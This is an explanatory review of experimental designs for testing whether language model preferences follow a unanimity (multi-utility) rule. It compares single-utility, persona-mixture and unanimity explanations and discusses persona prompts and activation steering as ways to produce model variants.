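# Experimental designs for detecting unanimity structure in language model preferences

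## What is unanimity structure, and why look for it in a language model?

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. When researchers repeatedly ask a model to choose between two outcomes, it reliably picks some over others, and they call this pattern its preferences. Preferences have unanimity structure when they follow several utility functions at once, each of which gives every outcome a number, with larger numbers for better outcomes. The model strictly prefers x to y only if every function ranks x at least as high as y and at least one ranks it higher. If some functions rank x higher and others rank y higher, the model is undecided. Economists developed the idea for people and committees whose values conflict. Researchers have recently begun applying it to language models, and published studies have run only some of the experiments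 needed for a full test.

GPT-4o's choices between money and a car illustrate what a test for unanimity structure has to interpret. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked the OpenAI model whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". It answered "A" both before and after they swapped the options, so it chose the money in one order and the car in the other. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the amount was $1,000, it chose the car in both.

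Mazeika and colleagues read the split at $3,000 as indifference. On their reading, GPT-4o ranks the car and the $3,000 about equally, so it answers "A" in either order when forced to choose. Across a wide range of models, the utilities they fitted predicted unseen choices better when they averaged the two orders, which turns an "always A" pair into a 50–50 pair. That is a good reason to treat the pair as undecided, but it doesn't explain why it is undecided. GPT-4o might instead be able to express two value systems, one that prices the car at $2,000 and one that prices it at $8,000. Both would take $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, but they would disagree at $3,000. This explanation fits the answers as well as indifference does. Raising the offer to $3,100 would help to separate the two explanations, because it should break an exact tie but change nothing if the two value systems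 are $6,000 apart.

### Preferences with gaps

Decision theorists describe an agent by a preference relation, which specifies for each pair of options whether one is at least as good as the other. Write x ≿ y for "x is at least as good as y". If x ≿ y holds and y ≿ x does not, the agent strictly prefers x. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between x and y. If neither holds, the options are incomparable. A relation is complete if no pair is incomparable, and transitive if x ≿ y and y ≿ z together imply x ≿ z.

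John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who gave expected utility theory its axioms, thought completeness "very dubious" as an idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, mentions an everyday case, a buyer who compares cars on price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. If one car is better on all four, the choice is plain. Often each car is better on two, and the buyer may have no settled way to weigh style against safety.

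A smaller example has four options with two scores each, where higher is better on both: A = (3,1), an improved version of A = (4,2), B = (1,3) and C = (0,0). We treat each score as a utility function and count one option as preferred to another exactly when it is higher on both scores.

| Pair | First score | Second score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved A and A | 4 beats 3 | 2 beats 1 | Improved A preferred |
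| A and C | 3 beats 0 | 1 beats 0 | A preferred |
| Improved A and C | 4 beats 0 | 2 beats 0 | Improved A preferred |
| B and C | 1 beats 0 | 3 beats 0 | B preferred |
| A and B | 3 beats 1 | 1 loses to 3 | Undecided |
| Improved A and B | 4 beats 1 | 2 loses to 3 | Undecided |

The last two rows matter most because the improved A is better than A on both scores but still does not beat B. An agent that simply adds the scores would give A and B 4 points each and be indifferent between them, but it would give the improved A 6 points and prefer it to B. If preferences are transitive and A is exactly as good as B, anything better than A is also better than B. So a pair that stays undecided after a small, clear improvement to one side was not a tie. Philosophers call such an improvement a sweetener. A large enough sweetener decides the pair even under unanimity. Raising A to (5,3), for example,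 makes it equal to B on the second score and better on the first, so it beats B.

### The multi-utility theorem

The example began with two functions and derived a relation with gaps. In 2004 three economists proved that functions can also be derived from such a relation. Their result applies to lotteries (options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities) and requires two conditions besides transitivity.

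The first is independence. For any lotteries p, q and r and any α strictly between 0 and 1,

p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≿ αq + (1−α)r.

An agent that prefers $10,000 to a car should also prefer a coin flip between $10,000 and a kayak to a coin flip between the car and the kayak, because the kayak is the same on both sides and should make no difference. The other condition is continuity. If p ≿ q holds for every pair in a sequence of lottery pairs that converges to a final pair, it also holds for the final pair.

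Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed that a relation with these properties, complete or not, always has a set U of utility functions behind it such that

p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p according to u. Strict preference follows from this. The agent strictly prefers p if p ≿ q holds and q ≿ p fails, and q ≿ p fails just when some function puts p ahead. That gives the unanimity rule: no function ranks p lower and at least one ranks it higher.

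This works for a geometric reason, which Leonetti sets out in general form. We can picture each preference p ≿ q as an arrow from q to p. Independence means that only the arrow's direction matters, not its starting point or length. Transitivity means that the sum of two permitted arrows is also permitted. The permitted directions therefore form a convex cone, and continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it includes its boundary. Every closed convex cone is the intersection of a collection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to a utility function whose expected value never falls along the arrows in it. If the relation is complete, one half-space is enough, which gives the classical theorem with a single utility function.

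Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, began this line of work with a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops completeness. The later theorem by Dubra and colleagues assumes that the outcomes form a compact metric space. Leonetti showed that, for lotteries with finitely many possible results, the theorem holds for any finite or countably infinite list of outcomes and can fail only for larger ones. Its technical limits therefore don't matter for experiments like that of Mazeika and colleagues, which used 500 outcomes.

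The set U is not unique. Leonetti shows that two sets represent the same relation only if they generate the same closed cone of functions, once constants are free to vary. Preferences therefore stay the same if a function is multiplied by a positive number, if a constant is added to it, or if the set gains a weighted average of functions already in it. In the example above, the average of the two scores could be added as a third function. It gives A and B 2 points each, the improved A 3 and C 0, and every row of the table stays the same. An experimenter therefore can't tell from choices alone whether the agent has two value systems or three, and the functions need not correspond to real parts of the agent.

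When the options are sure outcomes rather than lotteries, any transitive relation that counts each option as at least as good as itself has a unanimity representation. To build one, make a function for each option z that gives 1 to everything at least as good as z and 0 to everything else. One option is then at least as good as another exactly when every function gives it at least as high a value. Some set of functions will therefore fit any transitive choices a model makes, so a claim of unanimity structure is informative only if the experimenter names the set beforehand and measures it separately. This is why the experiments compare a model's ordinary choices with the choices it makes when playing other characters.

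Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) prove a related result in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat a model's probabilities over possible outputs as a pool of subagents' probabilities, combined by a weighted geometric mean. Any distribution that gives every output some chance can be split this way into any chosen number of distinct subagents, from two upwards, so the existence of such a split is weak evidence that the model contains those subagents. (They also use the word "unanimous", but in a different sense, for groups in which every member gains by joining the pool.)

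### Why a model might carry several value systems

The case for looking at language models starts with how developers train them. In pre-training, the first phase, a model learns to predict text by many authors who wanted different things. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting this text well requires modelling the people who wrote it. To continue a web forum discussion, for instance, a model needs some representation of each participant's goals and temperament. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate this way personas. In their view, later training refines one persona, the helpful Assistant that users meet in a chat product, though they are unsure how fully this explains AI assistants.

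The simplest way for an experimenter to call up other personas is a persona prompt, an instruction placed before the question. Mazeika and colleagues used "You are Joe Biden", among others. Steering instead changes the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. The experimenter adds a steering vector, a list of the same length, to these activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, including editor, jester and oracle, and averaged the activations over the responses in each role. They subtracted the average for all fully played roles from the average for the Assistant to get a direction pointing towards the Assistant. When they steered the models away from the Assistant along this direction at a middle layer, the models became more likely to take on other identities.

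A conditioned variant is the same model answering under one persona prompt, one steering vector or one character fine-tune (extra training that instils a character). The unconditioned model has none of these. In a chat model, it is the Assistant, which is itself a persona rather than a neutral ground beneath the others. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines its default as the model's behaviour when it receives only the task text. The study found no clear sign of a preference that all personas share and that might belong to a single underlying agent.

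Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives from an amalgamation of many character archetypes, so it might hold firm preferences only where those archetypes agree. This is a conjecture. Training might equally have blended the archetypes into one weighted average, which would rank every option, like the agent above that added its scores. With some random error added, that is the single-utility noise model. Or each answer might come from one ranking drawn at random from several, which is a persona mixture. Both models can produce split answers without any unanimity rule.

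*Incoherent Values?* (Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) contrasts two pictures of a language model, one as a superposition of a vast number of characters with no stable identity, and the other as a system with stable values of its own. Unanimity structure would fall between them. The model would contain many characters but still have a stable, transitive core of firm preferences that no persona in the set would reverse. A change of persona could tip the remaining, undecided pairs, so the difference between firm and undecided affects how far anyone can rely on a model's choices. A study that assumes a single utility function can't make this distinction, and records an undecided pair as a near-tie.

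### From answers to choice probabilities

Experimenters cannot observe a preference relation directly, so they usually estimate it with forced choices. They describe two outcomes, ask the model which is preferable, and accept only "A" or "B" as an answer. A single answer is weak evidence because it may depend on the order of the options or on random sampling of the model's words. Experimenters therefore repeat the question, half the time in each order, and compute the choice probability P(x,y), the share of trials in which the model picks x over y. For the car and the $3,000, it was 0.5. A choice is decisive if the model picks the same option at least as often as a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.9, or 18 of 20 trials. Experimenters use the decisive choices to estimate the strict part of the relation, the set of all pairs on which the model strictly prefers one option.

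The sampling settings affect this estimate. Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked each prompt ten times at temperature 1.0, where the model's answers vary in line with its own probabilities. Ajavi and colleagues ran ten trials in each order at temperature 0, where the model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. They report that most choice probabilities lay near 0 or 1, but temperature 0 exaggerates how firm the model's preferences are. If a model leans towards an option with probability 0.55 in both orders, it will pick that option in practically all 20 trials, and the pair will be counted as decisive. If choice probabilities were also near 0 or 1 at other settings, there would be little room for an undecided region, and the model could not be following the agreement of value systems that clash over many pairs.

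Forced choice can also conceal a gap. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a person who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an observer, since she may choose at random and reverse her choice when offered the same options again. A language model that has to choose might do the same, or it might always pick the option listed first, as GPT-4o did with the car. It might also favour the same option in both orders for some other reason, such as its more familiar wording. In that last case, the choice probability goes to 0 or 1, and the pair enters the estimated strict part even though the model has no preference between the options.

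## What would each rival explanation predict?

A choice probability of 0.5 can come from a near-tie between two options, from switching between two rankings, or from a rule that requires agreement when there is none. An experimenter can tell these apart only if each explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. This section compares four explanations: two versions of the single-utility noise model (softmax and Thurstonian), the persona mixture, and the unanimity rule.

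### One utility function plus random error

In the softmax model, the choice probability depends only on the gap between two utilities:

P(x,y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))).

Equal utilities give a choice probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.9. The gap equals the log-odds of the choice, ln(P/(1−P)), so log-odds add along a chain of comparisons. If a model picks x over y and y over z with probability 0.73 each, it should pick x over z with probability 0.88.

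Softmax sampling is compatible with both a single utility function and a mixture of personas. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) proves that sampling from these probabilities is equivalent to adding independent random error, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. But these logits belong to the labels "A" and "B" in one particular prompt, and any probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some logit gap, including a probability that a mixture of personas produces. The single-utility model makes the further claim that one function u accounts for the gaps in all the prompts.

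Buchanan and Foster tested a version of that claim on models' choices between investment portfolios. The choices were transitive or very nearly so, and the models reliably rejected portfolios that were worse on both risk and return. The differences in value between options were less stable. Moving an option to another position in the menu could change the value a model assigned to it, and adding a clearly worse third portfolio could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. A single utility function may therefore rank the options correctly without predicting the choice probabilities.

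The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, lets some options be noisier than others. Mazeika and colleagues used this version. They gave each outcome o a utility that varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with its own mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). If the utilities of different outcomes vary independently, then

P(x,y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

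where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Because this model gives each option its own variance, one very noisy option can produce the pattern that normally points to incomparability. Suppose $1,000 has mean 0, $1,100 has mean 0.2, and both have a standard deviation of 0.1. The model then picks the larger sum with probability 0.92. Now add a holiday with mean 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3. It wins about 51% of the time against $1,000 and about 49% against $1,100. The extra $100 is a clear improvement, but it does not decide the choice against the holiday.

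### What the Thurstonian fit showed

Mazeika and colleagues had 500 outcomes, which made too many pairs to ask about them all, so they chose pairs in rounds. They first compared each outcome with a few others chosen at random and fitted the means and variances. They then picked new pairs, favouring those whose outcomes had close means and few comparisons so far, and refitted the model.

Mazeika and colleagues did this for 23 language models. Larger models chose more firmly, and their choices were more consistent when the wording or order changed. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, became rarer as models grew, and their estimated probability fell below 1% in the largest models. The fitted utilities also predicted unseen choices more accurately in larger models. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge with scale and that a utility function describes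 models' preferences increasingly well as the models grow.

This is good evidence that large models do not choose haphazardly, but much weaker evidence that they have one utility function rather than several. If x is better than y on every function in a set, it is also better on any average that gives each function some weight. A single fitted function can therefore predict every decisive choice of a model that follows a unanimity rule. In the earlier four-option example, the sum of the two scores mispredicts only the choice between B and the improved A. The accuracy measure could easily miss such an error, because Mazeika and colleagues converted each choice probability into a win for one option before scoring, so a pair at 0.52 counted the same as a pair at 0.99.

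The procedure for choosing pairs also relied on the single-utility fit. Two value systems might rank a pair in opposite orders even if its fitted means are far apart, but after the first round the procedure would seldom select such a pair.

Another explanation is that split answers reflect indifference. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes a warning about this from Davidson and Marschak, who studied random choice in the 1950s. They wrote that if researchers treat every inconsistency as indifference, indifference will probably become "all-pervasive". A single-utility model can account for almost any split answer this way, so the split pairs need a separate test.

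### Several rankings and a random draw

In a persona mixture, the choice probability is a weighted average:

P(x,y) = w₁P₁(x,y) + w₂P₂(x,y) + … + w_K P_K(x,y).

Here P_k(x,y) is the probability that persona k picks x over y, and w_k is the probability of drawing that persona. The weights are positive and sum to 1.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, illustrate the idea with a politician who, each time a question comes up, answers as either an unwavering republican or a socialist, with equal probability. Each answer fits a coherent outlook, but the politician may take the opposite side of the same issue the next day. Economists often use such models for populations, where the random draw selects a person and each person is consistent. Ok and Tserenjigmid argue that the same model can describe quite irrational behaviour when applied to one individual.

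A mixture of utilities can behave differently from a single utility with extra noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that an average of several Gaussian random utility models need not have the Gaussian form. Suppose a model chooses between money and a car, with two thirds of the weight on personas that value the car at $2,000 and one third on personas that value it at $8,000, and no persona makes errors. As the offer rises, the probability of taking the money jumps from 0 to 0.67 at $2,000, stays there until $8,000 and then jumps to 1. A softmax model with one utility that rises smoothly with money would produce a smooth curve. An experimenter could look for the flat stretch by asking about many amounts.

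Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture to seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders. In the fitted formula, each component k has its own scores θ_k and its own probability α_k of answering by a coin flip:

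P_k(x,y) = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_k(x) − θ_k(y)))).

To guard against overfitting, Chawla and colleagues held out all the answers for some pairs and predicted them from the rest. The mixture matched or beat a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the half-life and car-crash tasks. The number of component rankings varied widely. On the car-crash dilemmas, Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B had an effective count of 4.89. The 4.89 is less reliable because the method recovered up to four components well in simulated data but did worse with five.

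These components may not be value systems, because four of the seven models also needed several rankings for city populations, which have a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two components and forty-first in the component with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that they have no independent check on the components. Half of their prompts gave the model a persona, such as a professional comedian, and they pooled those answers with the rest. The study compared mixtures of rankings with single rankings and did not test a unanimity rule.

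Measuring the personas separately would supply the missing check. Gilg and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to each of six personas and to the Assistant, using 6,000 tasks. No two of the seven sets of utilities correlated more strongly than 0.51. With measurements like these, an experimenter can put each P_k into the mixture formula and compare the result with the unconditioned model.

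The choice of personas matters a great deal because the explanations differ mainly on disputed pairs. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model simulate US politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. A mixture of Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would therefore look almost like a single ranking. Adding Trump would create many disputed pairs.

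### Decisive only under agreement

The unanimity rule supplies no probability formula, only the condition for strictly preferring x to y:

u_k(x) ≥ u_k(y) for every k, and u_k(x) > u_k(y) for at least one k.

If neither option meets this condition against the other, the choice probability should lie between 0.1 and 0.9 (for a decisiveness threshold of 0.9), but the rule doesn't determine where in that range.

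An experimenter who wants an exact number has to add a second step. The two-stage Luce rule, which Ok and Tserenjigmid analyse for choice in general, provides one. It first removes any option that another available option beats under a partial order. It then picks among the remaining options in proportion to fixed positive weights v. If the unanimity relation serves as the partial order, a pair has only three possibilities:

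- P(x,y) = 1 if x is strictly preferred.
- P(x,y) = 0 if y is strictly preferred.
- P(x,y) = v(x) / (v(x) + v(y)) if neither is preferred.

With equal weights, the model picks each option in an undecided pair with probability 0.5. But if x has nine times the weight of y, the model picks x with probability 0.9 and appears to have a firm preference. Testing for unanimity therefore requires assuming that whatever breaks the deadlock does not favour one option that heavily. Using this rule for language models is a proposal, and experimenters would have to estimate the weights from pairs outside the test.

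### A worked example

Suppose an experiment finds that three conditioned variants of a model pick x over y with probabilities 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. What should the unconditioned model do?

| Explanation | Calculation | Predicted P(x,y) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of the three | (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.10) / 3 | 0.67 |
| Softmax on averaged log-odds | (2.94 + 2.94 − 2.20) / 3 = 1.23 | 0.77 |
| The model simply is the first persona | Same as that persona | 0.95 |
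| Unanimity rule | The variants disagree | Between 0.1 and 0.9 |

The softmax row assumes that training blended the three value systems into a single average. Without that assumption, a single-utility model predicts nothing from the variants and can fit any result on one pair. Averaging utilities also requires a common scale. Gilg and colleagues had to standardise their utilities before comparing personas, because a Thurstonian fit does not fix the zero point or unit of utility. The log-odds calculation uses each variant's own noise as the unit, so a variant that answers more consistently has more influence on the average. The mixture formula avoids this problem because it averages probabilities.

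At a threshold of 0.9, only the first-persona explanation predicts a decisive choice. An undecided result would count against that explanation but would not favour unanimity over the mixture or the average. Twenty trials can't separate 0.67 from 0.77, because the standard error is about 0.1, but with 200 trials it falls to about 0.03. For open-weight models, an experimenter can avoid sampling error by reading the logits for "A" and "B" directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. All measurements must use the same temperature. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1 becomes 0.94 at temperature 0.25, which turns an undecided pair into a decisive one.

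The predictions diverge further for pairs where support is strong and opposition is mild. If the two variants that favour x choose it with probability 0.999 and the third still chooses it with probability 0.10, averaging the log-odds predicts x with probability 0.98, because strong support can outweigh mild opposition in an average. The mixture predicts only 0.70, because it gives each persona a fixed share of the answers. The unanimity rule still predicts no decisive choice.

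### Why agreed pairs cannot separate a mixture from unanimity

If every persona has a strict ranking and follows it without error, each P_k(x,y) is 1 or 0, and the mixture's probability of choosing x over y is the total weight of the personas that rank x above y. Every persona has positive weight, so this probability is 1 only if all of them rank x above y. The mixture therefore decides a pair with probability 1 exactly when all its personas agree on that pair, and a unanimity rule over the same rankings decides the same pairs.

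Both explanations predict that the unconditioned model will be firm wherever the personas agree, so more data on agreed pairs cannot distinguish between them.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, give an example of how completely rival explanations can overlap. A person chooses x over y half the time and x over z half the time, but always chooses y over z. When all three are available, she picks x or y with equal probability. Indifference cannot explain this, since someone indifferent between x and each of the others should also be indifferent between y and z. They find it more reasonable to suppose that she is indecisive about x. But a fair coin flip between the ranking x, y, z and the ranking y, z, x would produce the same choice frequencies.

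Real choices also contain mistakes, so a test cannot require a choice probability of one. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time probably prefers x and occasionally slips. A threshold of 0.9 allows for such slips, but it also means a mixture can be decisive when a few personas disagree. If 19 of 20 equally likely, error-free personas prefer x, the mixture chooses x with probability 0.95. The unanimity rule predicts no decisive choice on that pair, because one persona disagrees. Three equally weighted personas can't provide this contrast, since a single error-free dissenter already lowers the mixture's probability of choosing x to 0.67.

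Disputed pairs can also separate the two explanations, because a mixture has to use the same weights everywhere. If personas 1 and 2 favour one option and persona 3 favours the other, an equal mixture without errors predicts that the model will choose the first option with probability 0.67 in every such pair. A unanimity rule allows this probability to vary from pair to pair. If the weights estimated from one group of disputed pairs also predicted the choice probabilities in another, that would be strong evidence for a mixture.

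When personas make errors, even a pair they agree on can occasionally rule out a mixture, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest component. If every variant picks x with probability 0.8 and the unconditioned model picks it with probability 0.97, no mixture of those variants fits. A single utility function with less noise would fit, though, so this result alone would not establish unanimity.

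Menus of three options can reveal more than pairs. Suppose the coin-flipping politician prefers a large tax cut to a small one and a small one to none when answering as a republican, and reverses the order when answering as a socialist. The politician then splits 50–50 on every pair. When offered all three options, the politician never picks the small cut, because neither persona ranks it first. A unanimity rule keeps the small cut available because neither alternative beats it on both rankings. The two-stage rule with equal weights would pick it a third of the time, as would a softmax model fitted to the even splits.

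A test with such a compromise option is still a proposal. The studies by Mazeika and colleagues and by Chawla and colleagues offered only pairs of options. The extra portfolio in Buchanan and Foster's study was plainly worse than another option, so a persona that cares about risk and return would have no reason to pick it.

### Predictions for each check

The predictions in the table below use a threshold of 0.9. They assume that the two single-utility models average the personas' values and that the personas in the mixture make no errors. The lottery predictions also assume that every utility function follows expected utility and that random error is as large for lotteries as for sure outcomes. The abstention row is the most tentative, because none of the formulas includes an option to decline.

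| Check | Softmax model | Thurstonian model | Persona mixture | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All variants firmly agree | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive |
| Some variants disagree | Decisive if the average gap is large | Decisive if the average gap is large relative to the noise | Decisive only if dissenters have at most 0.1 of the weight | Not decisive |
| x beats y and y beats z, each at 0.9 | x beats z at 0.99 | x beats z at 0.9 or more | x may beat z at only 0.8 | x beats z decisively |
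| A sweetener that wins at 0.9 against the original improves one side of an exact 50–50 pair | Rises to 0.9 | Rises, but may stay near 0.5 if the other option is very noisy | Stays at 0.5 unless the sweetener changes a persona's ranking of the pair | Stays undecided if the personas still disagree |
| Both sides of a 0.9 pair become coin flips with the same third outcome | Falls to 0.75 | Falls to about 0.74 | Unchanged | Stays decisive |
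| A compromise option joins two extremes, and all pairs are 50–50 | Chosen a third of the time | Chosen between a quarter and half of the time | Never chosen if no persona ranks it first | Can be chosen |
| The model may decline to choose | Declines on near-ties | Declines on near-ties and very noisy options | Rarely declines, because each persona has a ranking | Declines on disputed pairs, even if each side is firm |

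## How can the conditioned variants be produced?

The worked example above assumed three variants that disagreed about x and y. An experimenter has to make such variants by changing the text the model reads, its activations or its weights.

| Method | What changes | What it costs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | The text before the question | A few sentences, and it works on closed models | The model may only half adopt the role, or may repeat preferences that the prompt spelled out |
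| Activation steering | The activations, as the model processes the text | Access to the model's internals, and a search for the right layer and strength | Too strong a push gives strange answers, and some models barely respond |
| Character fine-tuning | The weights | Training data, a training run and a modified model for each character | Training may add values that the original model could not express |

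With any of these methods, each variant has to answer the same pairs as the unconditioned model, so the number of answers grows with the number of variants.

### What a persona prompt changes

Persona prompts are the easiest method, and Gilg and colleagues show how far such prompts can shift a model's choices. They showed Google's Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time, in random order, and recorded which one it chose to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five public collections and included real ChatGPT requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They compared the Assistant with six personas: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an "evil" man called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty.

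The evil persona's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, which is much closer to no relationship than to a reversal. If two personas' utilities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they put a random pair of tasks in the same order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This gives 45% agreement for the evil persona and the Assistant, and 67% for the two most similar personas, the mathematician and the strategist (r = 0.51). Agreement among all six is much rarer. Six unrelated rankings would all agree on only one pair in 32, so with a very varied set of personas, the unanimity rule predicts a firm choice on few pairs.

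The prompts also spell out many of the preferences that the experiment then measures. The mathematician's prompt describes someone who loves proofs and has no patience for creative writing, and this persona's three lowest-ranked tasks were all fiction. This result shows that Gemma followed the prompt but reveals little about any value system it had already learned. A prompt that only names a character, such as "You are Joe Biden", is more informative because the model has to fill in the preferences itself.

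Sometimes the model doesn't take on the role. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the evil prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused, described itself as a harmless AI assistant and recommended connection, growth and contribution. An experimenter who attributed that answer to the evil persona would be recording the Assistant's view instead.

### Do the personas take hold?

A usable variant also has to keep roughly the same values from one question to the next. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with 24 preference profiles on three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each profile corresponds to a set of weights in a utility function, which, apart from a constant scale, is

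U = m[(1 − a) × own money + a × other's money] − q × |own money − other's money| + e × environment.

The weight m covers money, a is the share of m that goes to the other player, q is aversion to inequality and e is concern for the environment. The sizes of m, q and e add up to 1. The prompts described these priorities in words, without numbers. Abels and colleagues then estimated the weights from the models' choices in three games where individual and shared interests conflict, and separately from 15 sets of one-off choices.

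The intended and estimated weights correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and at 0.83 in the one-off choices. The estimates were closest to the intended weights for extreme profiles. When the intended q was 1, the average estimate in the games was 0.98. But intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 produced nearly identical estimates, 0.47 and 0.48. A persona prompt can therefore produce a strongly egalitarian variant, but may not produce two variants that differ only modestly in the weight they put on money.

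The same persona could also behave differently in different settings. The purely environmental profile had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about preventing a collective loss, but only 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. Without any persona prompt, the models valued their own and their partner's money about equally in the one-off choices but were almost entirely self-interested in the games. An experimenter therefore can't measure a persona's utilities in one kind of task and assume they hold in another. Abels and colleagues used only one wording for each persona, so their results don't show how much the wording matters.

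Prompts can also change too much. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, changed a simulated user's attitude to risk and found that the model's choice between a bright orange and a grey phone case could change as well. This is not a mistake if the prompt leaves colour open, since people who enjoy risk might also like bright colours. Ren and colleagues therefore added a statement that the user had no colour preference. They measured the remaining shift as

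|P(orange | likes risk) − P(orange | avoids risk)|

and counted anything above 0.15 as a failure. They used 477 test scenarios, some about risk and colour and others about patience and sound, and ran them on five open-weight models.

Depending on the model, choices still shifted in 37.7% to 76.3% of the scenarios. When the prompt instead gave the user a definite preference, such as for muted colours, choices shifted in at most 3.6%. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Even when a model accurately reported that the user had no preference, the persona's attitude to risk could still affect the choice, so asking a persona to describe its preferences is not a sufficient check.

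This kind of drift can create false evidence against unanimity. Suppose the unconditioned model and a cautious persona both pick the grey case with probability 0.95, but a risk-loving persona picks it with probability 0.4. Under the unanimity rule, the unconditioned model should be undecided, so its firm choice counts against the rule. That is fair if the risk-loving persona represents a whole character, including its taste in colours, but not if the persona is supposed to isolate an attitude to risk. An experimenter can estimate the size of the problem by rewording each prompt and including pairs that the persona should not affect.

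### Steering the options and steering the character

Activation steering can move choices that persona prompts hardly affect. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, studied games in which a model divides money between itself and someone else. Most of the open-weight models tested offered close to an even split. Control vectors (another name for steering vectors) reliably moved the models towards maximising their own payoff. Persona prompts had less effect, and their effect was weaker and less reliable in newer models. Gilg and colleagues may have seen larger changes from persona prompts because they described what each persona liked and disliked, whereas Cook and colleagues gave their personas demographic or social characteristics. Steering worked less well in a job-search task that required a series of decisions than it did in the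 games.

A large effect on choices does not make a steering method suitable for producing variants, as another experiment by Gilg and colleagues shows. They trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts the utility of a task from the model's activations h:

predicted utility = w·h + b.

They fitted w, which they call the preference vector, only to the Assistant's choices. On new tasks, its predictions correlated at 0.867 with the Assistant's utilities in Gemma-3-27B. They then applied it to activations recorded under the other prompts. For the evil persona, the predictions correlated at +0.243 with that persona's own utilities. A probe that had learned only what the Assistant likes should have produced a negative correlation, because the two personas' utilities correlate at −0.146. The personas therefore seem to share part of their internal representation of value even though they value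 different things.

Gilg and colleagues next added the preference vector to the activations over one task's words and subtracted it from those over the other's. Averaged over the six personas, the probability that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.05 with the strongest steering against it to about 0.95 with the strongest steering towards it. Even the evil persona chose harmless tasks when the steering favoured them. In the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted utilities even more accurately, but in a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved the choice probability by at most 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not bring the effect up to Gemma's level.

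Producing variants by steering the options in this way is circular, because the experimenter chooses which option to push and that option then wins. By the probe's formula, adding cw to one option's activations and subtracting it from the other's widens the predicted utility gap by 2c|w|², whatever the options are. Where this steering works, an experimenter could make ten "variants" agree that $1,000 is better than $10,000, or disagree about it, without learning anything about the model's value systems. In Gemma, steering made six personas with very different tastes choose the favoured task nearly every time, overriding the differences that a unanimity test needs.

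Steering towards a character avoids this problem. The experimenter builds a vector v from the character's answers to unrelated questions and adds it at every position in the prompt. Both options then receive the same push, and the predicted gap between them does not change:

w·(h₁ + v) − w·(h₂ + v) = w·h₁ − w·h₂.

If the model now chooses differently, its later processing must have turned the character into a preference, without the experimenter deciding which option to favor. This inference holds only if the text that produced the vector doesn't mention the outcomes in the test.

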